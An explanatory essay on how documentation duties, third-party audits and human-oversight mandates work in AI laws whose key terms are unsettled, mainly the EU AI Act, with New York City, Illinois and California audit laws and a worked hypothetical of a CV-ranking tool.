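# Documentation, audits and human oversight in AI regulation: what they achieve where the law's terms are unsettled

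## The three duties and the laws that impose them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on three kinds of duty. A documentation duty requires a company to keep records of what an AI system is for, how the company built and tested it, and why the company believes it meets the law. In a third-party audit, an outsider examines the system or the company behind it and reports whether it meets a stated criterion. A human-oversight mandate requires that a person be able to understand, question, override or stop the system's output. The European Union, several US states and New York City have adopted these duties in different combinations, in laws whose central terms, such as "AI system", "high-risk" and "appropriate", are still partly unsettled.

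### What each duty requires

Documentation duties respond to the opacity of many AI systems. The European Commission points out in its overview *AI Act* that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system has made a particular decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. A record written beforehand gives a regulator something to compare with what the system later did. According to the Commission's *Article 11* page, the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to draw up a technical file describing its design before the system goes on the market, and to keep the file up to date. The file must demonstrate compliance and give the authorities enough information to check it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Once running, the system also automatically logs what it does, and the organisation using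 it must keep these logs for at least six months.

Companies write these records themselves and have something to lose from what they disclose. Third-party audits address this weakness. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts the new audit requirement in Illinois with earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents and self-reporting. These audits are usually compared with audits of company accounts. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of the US bills, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accounting firms stake their reputation on every set of books they sign, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off those of the energy company Enron. But the example also counts against relying on audits, because Enron had an auditor throughout.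 Accountants also work to detailed, binding standards, whereas by the Coalition's own account the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, is voluntary.

Human oversight under the EU AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met every other requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Some oversight rules also rest on the view that a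 person should not have to accept a serious decision made without human involvement, even if the machine was right.

### Data protection, hiring and frontier models

That second motive underlies Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still insist that a human intervene.

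New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, deals only with employment. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

The newer American laws instead cover "frontier" models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires the largest developers of these models to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on such developers, but neither required an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois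 act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

California followed in September 2026 with two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 also bars anyone outside the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit.

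### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is much broader than any of these. It sorts AI systems by risk. The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk AI systems come next and must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban. Documentation and human oversight, in the sense described above, are requirements of this tier.

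The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first arises under product law, when the system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. The second is when the system is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, which has eight headings, including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. Below that tier, certain systems carry only transparency duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, for instance, that providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format. The Act requires very little of other systems.

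The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. That chapter regulates models by their capabilities, regardless of how people later use them, and requires developers to keep technical documentation about them.

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. One organisation can be both, such as an employer that commissions a hiring tool and puts it into service under its own name. The provider also has considerable influence over whether a system is high-risk, because the listed high-risk uses depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical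 documentation (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The high-risk rules are modelled on EU product-safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and electrical goods. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies translate them into technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. Before sale, the provider carries out or commissions a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, and national authorities police the market afterwards.

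The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers carry out their own conformity assessments under seven of the eight headings of listed uses, including employment. Among these uses, the Act can require assessment by a notified body, a private organisation authorised by a member state, only for biometric systems. Even then, a provider that applies harmonised standards in full can usually choose to assess its own system. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure that already governs the product.

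### The timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than four weeks before that date the EU postponed them by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, more than three years after the Commission requested the set.

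The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; EU and national governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these and the earlier rules |
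| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking duty for older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the documentation and oversight duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

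Even in December 2027, the duties may not apply to many systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

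### A tool that ranks CVs

To see who owes which duty, suppose that a software company, the vendor, sells a tool that compares job applicants' CVs with the job description, scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Recruiters can depart from the ranking. Several employers in the EU use the tool, and one of them also fills posts in New York City. The vendor first puts the tool on the market in 2028, so the exemption for old systems does not apply.

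The tool is a high-risk AI system. *Employment*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, places a tool with almost the same description under the recruitment heading of Annex III. Recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" that tool's recommendations, but it still falls under the heading because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

The vendor is the provider, so the documentation duty falls mainly on it. Before the first sale, it must compile the technical file, carry out the conformity assessment and affix the CE marking. It must also design the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it, for instance by letting the recruiter see what a score is based on and override the ranking.

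Each employer is a deployer and, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", follow the vendor's instructions, keep the logs that it controls, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The vendor and the employer therefore share the oversight duty, with the vendor making intervention possible and the employer supplying someone who can intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply to an employer that let the tool reject low scorers before anybody had looked at their CVs.

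None of these laws requires the vendor to have its tool independently audited. Under the EU Act, the vendor assesses itself and can put the tool on sale without outside review. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An ordinary CV-ranking tool would use far less, so the law does not apply to it. If the vendor built its tool on another company's frontier model, the Illinois audit would fall on that company and would examine how it handles catastrophic risks, not whether the ranking treats applicants fairly. California's AB 1405 would limit the vendor's choice of auditor if it voluntarily ordered an audit there. Only New York City's law requires an independent audit before the tool can be used, and it places that duty on the employer.

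### What the duties take for granted

This allocation looks clear because the example fits well within the Commission's description, but small changes to the tool would make it uncertain. The same worked examples include a system that only organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search, which the Commission treats as exempt from the high-risk rules. If the vendor sold such a database and it sorted search results by relevance, the vendor would have to decide whether it was organising applicants or ranking them. If the tool only counted keywords, the vendor might doubt that it was an AI system at all, since the Act's definition covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A company that answers either question in its own favour does not have to write the file.

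Even when the law clearly applies, what it requires can be unclear. People must be able to "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, with measures "commensurate" with its risks, but the Act sets no error rate or review time at which oversight becomes effective. An auditor cannot report whether a company complies without knowing what compliance requires. The EU's legislators have acknowledged that at least one term was unclear. They rewrote the definition of "safety component" in the Digital Omnibus because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems qualified.

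Each of the three duties thus depends on terms that the law leaves partly unsettled. Records, audits and overseers might still make such a law usable by producing evidence and settled routines while the meaning of its terms is worked out. Or they might leave whoever compiles the file, signs the audit report or reviews the ranked list to decide what the terms mean.

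## What definitional uncertainty is and what would resolve it

Definitional uncertainty is doubt about what a legal term covers or demands, and more facts about the AI system would not remove it. Suppose a regulator has the CV-ranking tool's code, its training data and the outcome of every application it has scored. The regulator can work out how often the tool ranks a suitable applicant too low. But the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and testing cannot show whether the measured level is appropriate.

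### Missing facts, vagueness and discretion

Much of what people call uncertainty about AI is ignorance of facts. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Researchers can measure how likely the tool is to turn away suitable applicants and how badly this affects them. But ignorance and definitional uncertainty can get mixed together. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this has happened with "systemic risk", the category that brings extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models. In Carey's view, the category stands in for a lack of knowledge about what those models will do. Research could reduce that ignorance, but it would not show which effects count as systemic.

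Vagueness is a more general feature of language than definitional uncertainty. Nobody can give the exact height at which a person becomes tall, and this rarely matters. A vague word creates definitional uncertainty only when a legal duty depends on how a borderline case is classified. Legislators can sometimes settle the classification with a number, as Illinois did with the computing threshold in its audit law. But a number does not help when a term has several distinct meanings, as "AI model" does.

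Deliberate discretion is also different from definitional uncertainty. A court that may impose a fine up to a stated maximum has discretion over the amount, but everyone knows what the law means and who decides. Legislators often use words like "appropriate" to leave similar discretion, because the level of accuracy that suits a hiring tool may not suit a tumour scanner. Such a word becomes uncertain when the company that first applies it cannot tell how the authority that checks its choice will apply it.

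### Open texture and contested concepts

Careful drafting cannot remove all of these doubts. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture". Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but roller skates and a child's electric toy car are doubtful. He argued that such doubts arise because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and because their aim is incomplete. Until somebody arrives with a toy car, nobody has had to weigh quiet in the park against the pleasure of the children. Whoever decides the case makes the aim more definite and settles part of the meaning of "vehicle" for that rule.

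The EU encountered an unforeseen case before it had finished its AI law. The Commission published its proposal in 2021, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led negotiators to add rules for general-purpose models. Carey notes that these models fitted poorly into a scheme that sorted systems by their use.

A second source of doubt would remain even with perfect foresight. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use involves "endless disputes about their proper uses". Calling something by such a name praises it for an achievement with several parts, and people reasonably disagree about how much each part matters. Gallie thought these disputes were genuine because each side can support its use with good arguments, even though no argument will end them.

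Open texture can shrink as courts and regulators decide cases. An authority can also impose one meaning of a contested concept for the purposes of a law, but doing so takes a side, and it should expect the other sides to keep objecting. Both sources of doubt affect AI law's scope, the unit it regulates, its classification of uses, and the standard that a system must meet.

### Scope: is a scoring spreadsheet an AI system?

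The EU AI Act applies only to systems and models that fall under its definitions. Its definition of "AI system" has seven elements, and the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it the same way. The meanings below come mainly from *Recital 12*, which explains the term in the Act's preamble.

| Wording | Meaning | What it excludes |
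|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | It runs on machines | No software |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It has some independence from human involvement | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may go on learning while in use | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Its goals may be programmed in or remain unstated | Very little |
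| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It goes beyond basic data processing by learning, reasoning or modelling | Systems that only carry out rules written by people |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | An open list of outputs | Very little |
| "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its outputs can affect the setting in which it operates | Very little |

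Nearly all the work of separating AI from other software therefore falls to the word "infers".

The wording comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its members approved a revision that dropped "human-defined", because a system such as ChatGPT acquires some of its objectives in training, from imitating human text and from human feedback. They also added "infers" to stress the role of input, and "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

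That last change illustrates open texture. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, had pointed out that the 2019 wording arguably left out systems that generate content. The OECD's explanation treats content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the new word only clarifies what the old text already covered. Both readings of the old text are reasonable, and the disagreement is not about how any generative system works.

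A spreadsheet can be a hard case under the current wording. Suppose a small employer uses one to rank applicants instead of buying the vendor's tool. The spreadsheet adds up three points for a relevant degree and two for each year of experience. If the personnel manager chose the points, the spreadsheet follows "rules defined solely by natural persons", which *Recital 12* places outside the definition. If an analyst calculated the points from records of past hires, they came from data, and the recital lists learning from data as an example of inference. Yet the two spreadsheets could contain identical formulas. The answer is even less clear if the manager rounds the analyst's figures. The Commission's guidelines exclude standard spreadsheet software, but this does not settle the status of a scoring scheme built in it. Everyone can see how the spreadsheet works, so the remaining doubt is about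 the meaning of "infers" and "solely".

Excluding all simple tools would make AI easier to define, but would leave out some that do harm. O'Shaughnessy cites the algorithm that British regulators used to derive school grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It relied on decades-old statistical methods but raised the same concerns about bias that people associate with complex systems.

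### What a legal definition should do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. Under the principle of proportionality, the definition should not cover cases that need no regulation. It should also not miss cases that do, or the law will be ineffective. It should be precise and, at least in principle, understandable to people without expert knowledge, because people bound by a law must be able to know their obligations. As a matter of good practice, officials should be able to apply it easily using information they normally have, and it should still work as technology changes.

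Schuett then tests definitions of AI from computer scientists, lawyers and governments, including the OECD's 2019 text and, in a later version of the paper, the Commission's 2021 proposal. Of the requirements, the definitions clearly meet only flexibility. They cover game-playing programs that need no regulation, and some also miss dangerous systems. For example, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so it falls outside any definition of AI as the ability to achieve goals. Many define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself disputed. Schuett concludes that policymakers should set a law's scope by naming the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risks they want to reduce, without using the term "AI".

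The grades are one author's judgement, as Schuett acknowledges, and they do not cover the Act's final wording. The EU kept the term "AI" but partly adopted Schuett's alternative, since most duties depend on a list of uses. An overly broad definition does little harm when most of the systems it covers carry no duties, but precision is still a problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal tied the definition to an annex of named techniques, which would have been easier to check but would have needed updating as techniques changed. The final text drops the annex, which makes the definition more flexible but brings back some of the open texture that the list had reduced.

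### New York City's task force

New York City's attempt to oversee its own algorithms shows how much time can go into defining a law's scope. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives a detailed history. It was edited for the AI Now Institute, a research group that had campaigned for disclosure and whose co-founder sat on the task force the city later created. In August 2017 a council member, James Vacca, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. The council removed every disclosure duty from the proposal and in December voted 47–0 for a task force with 18 months to make recommendations.

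The law defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". When the task force convened in the summer of 2018, an initial priority was to work out what this covered, and according to Richardson it was still mainly debating the definition through the following autumn and winter. O'Shaughnessy reports that a city agency complained at one hearing that the definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that they had no consensus on a definition and had not reviewed any system in use in the city. In May they published a checklist for identifying automated decision systems, but task force members disagreed about what it contained at the public forum where it was announced.

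The official report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (November 2019) used the definition already in the law. It mentioned Microsoft Excel among the programs city employees use to analyse data and said that "some" such tools might be what people mean by automated decision systems, but did not say which. The members had also found that it was not always clear what counts as a "decision", since one official action may follow from a sequence of smaller ones.

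The task force considered more than 400 suggestions and agreed on recommendations about building the city's expertise, broadening public discussion and creating a formal management function. On the day the report came out, the mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. O'Shaughnessy therefore overstates the case in writing that by the end the task force's ambitions had narrowed to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. Besides the problem of definition, the task force faced a lack of facts, which made that problem worse. The city declined to provide a list of the systems it used, despite repeated requests from members outside government, so the members had no real cases on which to test a definition. The chairs wanted criteria for what counted as a system before anything else.

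### Unit: where does the model end and the system begin?

Even when a law clearly applies to a product, it may be unclear which part of the product it regulates. The EU AI Act places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and another on providers of high-risk AI systems. These providers are often different companies, so the boundary between model and system helps determine who must do what. The Act's preamble treats models as components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

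For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers for definitions, kept 37, and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's documents, which draw on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

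In the textbook, a model is a program's representation of how the world works. The program uses it to predict what an action would do, and another component chooses the action. The OECD's 2019 documents separated the two. A model represented the system's environment, while an "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD simplified the scheme and merged them. "AI model" replaced "operational logic" in the diagram, although the text still described a representation of the environment. By then many AI systems had no separate representation of the world, and the OECD (2024) widened the term to include them in an explanatory memorandum published that March. Sun and colleagues find five descriptions of a model in that memorandum, including a component of a system, a representation of something, and any function that maps inputs to outputs. They conclude that the successive revisions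 made the ambiguity worse.

According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD memorandum acknowledges that people interpret "model" differently and deliberately leaves liability aside. The OECD was not trying to allocate legal duties. A loose term does little harm in a voluntary framework, but it matters much more when a binding law uses it to assign obligations.

Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between model and system for AI built on neural networks, which includes today's chatbots. A model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them with any other components. Suppose the vendor builds its CV tool on another company's language model. The standing instructions it writes for the model belong to the system,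 as does a database of job descriptions that the tool consults. If the vendor also trains a small add-on to the model using an employer's past hiring decisions, the add-on belongs to the model because it contains trained parameters. A filter that screens the output may fall on either side of the boundary, depending on whether somebody trained it.

This gives engineers and lawyers a test they can apply by inspecting the product, which none of the OECD's versions did. But it has no legal force, and Sun and colleagues accept that people could call the line arbitrary. The add-on changes the model, and the proposal does not say when a changed model becomes a new one with the vendor as its provider. That question would matter most to the vendor. The amount of computing used is a poor guide to when that happens, because a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. Companies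 also draw the line between model and system in different places. OpenAI and Anthropic used to publish "model cards" about their products and now publish "system cards", while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters at the level of the product.

A court can sometimes decide a case without settling the boundary between model and system. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the sexual content came from the language model they had licensed. The court examined the developers' own conduct, including how they had changed the model's instructions and set its safety limits. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with their definitions. The boundary is harder to avoid when a law attaches duties to the model or the system before there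 is any conduct to examine. Carey sees a gap in the EU Act because its rules on systemic risk apply to models, but people encounter that risk through systems, and a system built on such a model may escape close oversight unless its use is on the high-risk list.

### Classification: is the use high-risk?

The EU AI Act does not define "high-risk", and Carey points out that neither its list of definitions nor its preamble develops the concept. A system is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product or because its use appears in Annex III. Carey finds the resulting notion of risk confused, since the same label covers physical dangers, which engineers can often quantify, and threats to democracy and fundamental rights, which are much harder to measure.

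As a drafting technique, though, a list has advantages. The vendor of the CV tool only has to check whether recruitment is on the list, which it is, and does not have to prove anything about the probability of harm. O'Shaughnessy argues that a broad definition combined with lists of applications can be both flexible and precise, provided that officials can update the lists easily. Some doubt remains with a list, but it is about how a use is described rather than how large a risk is.

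Suppose the vendor removes the scores and the ranking, and the tool instead writes a three-sentence summary of each CV. The Commission treats a tool that scores applicants as high-risk and one that only organises the information in their CVs as exempt. A summary organises information but also selects it, and a recruiter with 400 applications may read nothing else. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the tool is preparing for an evaluation or carrying one out. A study of how recruiters use the summaries would help, but the lawyers could accept all its findings and still disagree about how much selection amounts to evaluating a candidate. The other route to high-risk status had a similar problem, which is why the EU rewrote the definition of "safety component".

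The Act sorts general-purpose models into only two classes, those that present systemic risk and those that do not. A model can be placed in the first class because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a benchmark that moves whenever a company releases a better model. The Act also sets a threshold of computing power, but a provider whose model crosses it may argue that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it presents no such risk. Classification can therefore still depend on the imprecise term "systemic risk", even though the threshold is a precise number.

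### Standard: what is "appropriate", "acceptable" or fair?

The provider of a high-risk system must meet standards that contain few numbers. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and it requires that the residual risk, which is the risk remaining after all precautions, be "judged to be acceptable". For the CV tool, the provider makes that judgement first. It might compare the tool with recruiters working unaided, with competing products or with the best performance that is technically possible. Each comparison could give a different answer from the same test results, and the Act does not specify which one to use.

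With more experience, regulators and companies may settle on a customary level of accuracy for hiring tools, much as Hart would expect. Fairness is harder to settle because its parts can conflict. Take two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 are qualified, and the tool shortlists 40 of them and 10 unqualified applicants. In group B, 20 are qualified, and the tool shortlists 16 of them and 4 unqualified applicants.

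The tool treats the groups equally by two measures. In both groups, it shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it shortlists are qualified. But it shortlists 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A (10 of 50) and only 5% of those in group B (4 of 80), so the groups differ by a third measure. They also differ by a fourth, the share of all applicants shortlisted, which is half in group A and only a fifth in group B.

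Better engineering will not remove this conflict unless it removes the errors themselves. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists, and *v* the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The share of unqualified applicants who reach the shortlist is then

*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the result must differ between them unless the shortlist contains no unqualified applicants or the tool finds nobody qualified. Somebody has to decide which equality matters most. An employer may care most about the quality of its shortlist, while an unsuccessful applicant may care most about the chance of reaching it. Others will object that "qualified" already reflects who had access to education and earlier jobs.

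People can agree on every figure and still disagree about what is fair. Fairness closely fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept: it is a term of praise with several parts, which people rank differently for reasons others can understand. "Appropriate accuracy" becomes contested in the same way when the parties disagree about whose errors should count for more.

### Resolving a term and managing it

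These doubts differ, so a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another. Whatever the doubt, a measure resolves a term if, once it is in place, competent parties would classify the same case the same way for a reason that binds them. It manages the term if they still disagree but can act, record what they did and be held to account.

Agreement alone does not resolve a term. Employers might all treat their scoring spreadsheets as ordinary software because they copied the same template from a trade association, but the template binds nobody, and a court could reject it the first time somebody complained. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition do not resolve it either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission states in them. A binding rule is also not enough if informed people still apply it differently,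 as they would with "appropriate level of accuracy".

A term can be resolved for some cases and not for others. If the Court of Justice ruled that calculating points from past hires is inference, that would settle the status of the analyst's spreadsheet, but not that of the spreadsheet whose figures the manager had rounded. A term can also be resolved without moral agreement. If a legislature made equal shortlisting rates the legal test of fairness in hiring, people would know how the law classified the tool, even though many would think the legislature had chosen badly.

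Managing an unsettled term requires less than resolving it. Suppose an employer must record that it considers its spreadsheet ordinary software, give its reasons and name the person who decided. An inspector who disagrees can find the decision, challenge it and hold the employer responsible, even though they still disagree about what "infers" means. A procedural duty like this is a stabilising measure because it lets a law operate predictably while the meaning of its terms is still open.

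Some measures do neither. New York's checklist did not produce agreement even within the task force that issued it, and without a list of the city's systems the public could not see how any agency would apply it. A form on which the vendor ticks a box marked "appropriate accuracy" would do no better, because the vendor and the inspector might understand the phrase differently and the inspector could not tell from the tick whether they did.

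## Documentation duties: what the records contain and what they can prove

The EU AI Act requires substantive documentation, but how much a provider's records can later prove depends on what they contain, who can read them and what readers can check them against.

### The records for a high-risk system

Annex IV of the Act sets out the minimum contents of the technical file under nine headings, given in their amended form in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy. The file opens with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, its version, the hardware it runs on and the interface the deployer sees. The longest part covers development. The provider must explain its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs made to meet the law's requirements. The provider must also say where the training data came from and how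 they were selected, labelled and cleaned. The file must include test results, any potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

The remaining headings cover the system's accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, the suitability of its performance metrics, risk management, later changes to the system and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must also attach its declaration of conformity and list the harmonised standards it applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements, so the current shortage of standards makes the file longer.

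The technical file describes a version of a product, while logs record individual uses. Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record any events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. The Act lists specific events only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool has no such list, so it could log every applicant's score and every change a recruiter makes to the ranking, or log much less and argue that the rest was irrelevant.

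Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the known risks and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must include performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", although the technical file must cover it. An employer may therefore never see a difference in performance between men and women that the provider has recorded for the authorities.

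Finally, the provider must have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for complying with the law. Article 17 lists 13 areas these procedures must cover, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

| Record | Who can read it | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | National authorities on request; a notified body if one assesses the system | 10 years after the system enters the market |
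| Quality management documents | The same | 10 years after the system enters the market |
| Logs | The provider or deployer that controls them; authorities can request the provider's | Six months |
| Instructions for use | Deployers | 10 years, as part of the technical file |

### Evidence, commitment and prompt

A record can serve as evidence after something has gone wrong, commit its author to a stated purpose, or prompt the author to look for problems. These uses have different requirements, so a document that serves one well may be useless for another.

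A record is good evidence only if it predates the incident, identifies the version involved and still exists when somebody asks for it. That person also needs the power to obtain it and the skill to test its contents. Under the Act, a notified body has this role for the few biometric systems it assesses. It can demand more evidence, run its own tests and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. The vendor of the CV tool, however, examines its own file before sale. No outsider has to hold a copy, so an investigator who obtains the file years later must rely on the vendor's dates and signatures.

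National authorities can request the file, but many member states have been slow to set up supervision. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

A commitment must be specific enough for someone to show that its author has broken it. The intended purpose can be such a commitment because the Act defines it by the vendor's instructions and sales materials as well as its technical file. If the file says that the tool only ranks applicants, but a brochure promises to reject the bottom half automatically, an authority can use the brochure as evidence against the vendor. Deployers must follow the instructions, so an employer that rejects people automatically when the instructions rule this out is also in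 breach.

The same wording can protect the provider that wrote it. A company that makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, with all a provider's duties. The original provider must normally give that company technical documentation and access for testing. But a sentence in the instructions can remove this duty if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The new provider must still write its own technical documentation, but may have little information to put in it.

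Writing documentation can prompt developers to find faults even if no outsider reads it, provided the author can still change the product. Engineers who must report accuracy by group have to test by group, and may find a fault before the system is sold. A compliance officer who fills in the same heading after the design is final, by adapting last year's file, will probably find nothing. Automation could further separate writing the documentation from testing the product. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) and *MetaGAI* (2026) both deal with using language models to write documentation about other models. That could save developers time and fill empty sections, but a developer that has a machine draft the section on limitations need not look for any. Direct evidence that paperwork makes developers find faults is scarce, since most studies count what documents contain and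 do not examine what changed while developers wrote them.

### Four entries from the CV tool's file

Suppose the vendor is preparing version 2.1 of its tool for sale and drafts the following entries. All the figures are invented.

| Heading | Draft entry | What an inspector can check | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The tool ranks applicants for office jobs to assist recruiters, who make the final decision. | Whether the instructions and advertising describe the same use | How much a recruiter must do before the tool merely "assists" |
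| Training data | The vendor trained the tool on 180,000 applications that 40 employers received between 2019 and 2026. Women sent 46% of them. The data are sufficiently representative. | The number of applications, their sources and dates, and the 46% | "Sufficiently representative" |
| Accuracy | The test set contained 500 men and 500 women whom recruiters had judged qualified. The tool shortlisted 82% of the men and 78% of the women. This accuracy is appropriate. | The size of the test set and both percentages | "Appropriate", and the recruiters' view of who was "qualified" |
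| Risks | Qualified applicants with a career break ranked nine places lower on average than those without one. The vendor removed employment dates from the input, and the gap fell to three places. The remaining risk is acceptable. | The change to the input and both gaps | "Acceptable" |

Every entry except the first combines measurements with a conclusion that does not follow from them. The Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the provider intends the system to be used on. The vendor can compare its 180,000 applications with those of current applicants for office jobs and report that the share of women is, say, four percentage points lower in the training data. Neither Article 10, which contains the requirement, nor Annex IV sets a maximum difference. The accuracy entry has the same problem, and it also depends on the opinions of the recruiters who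 labelled the test set. If they undervalued foreign degrees, a tool that did the same would score well.

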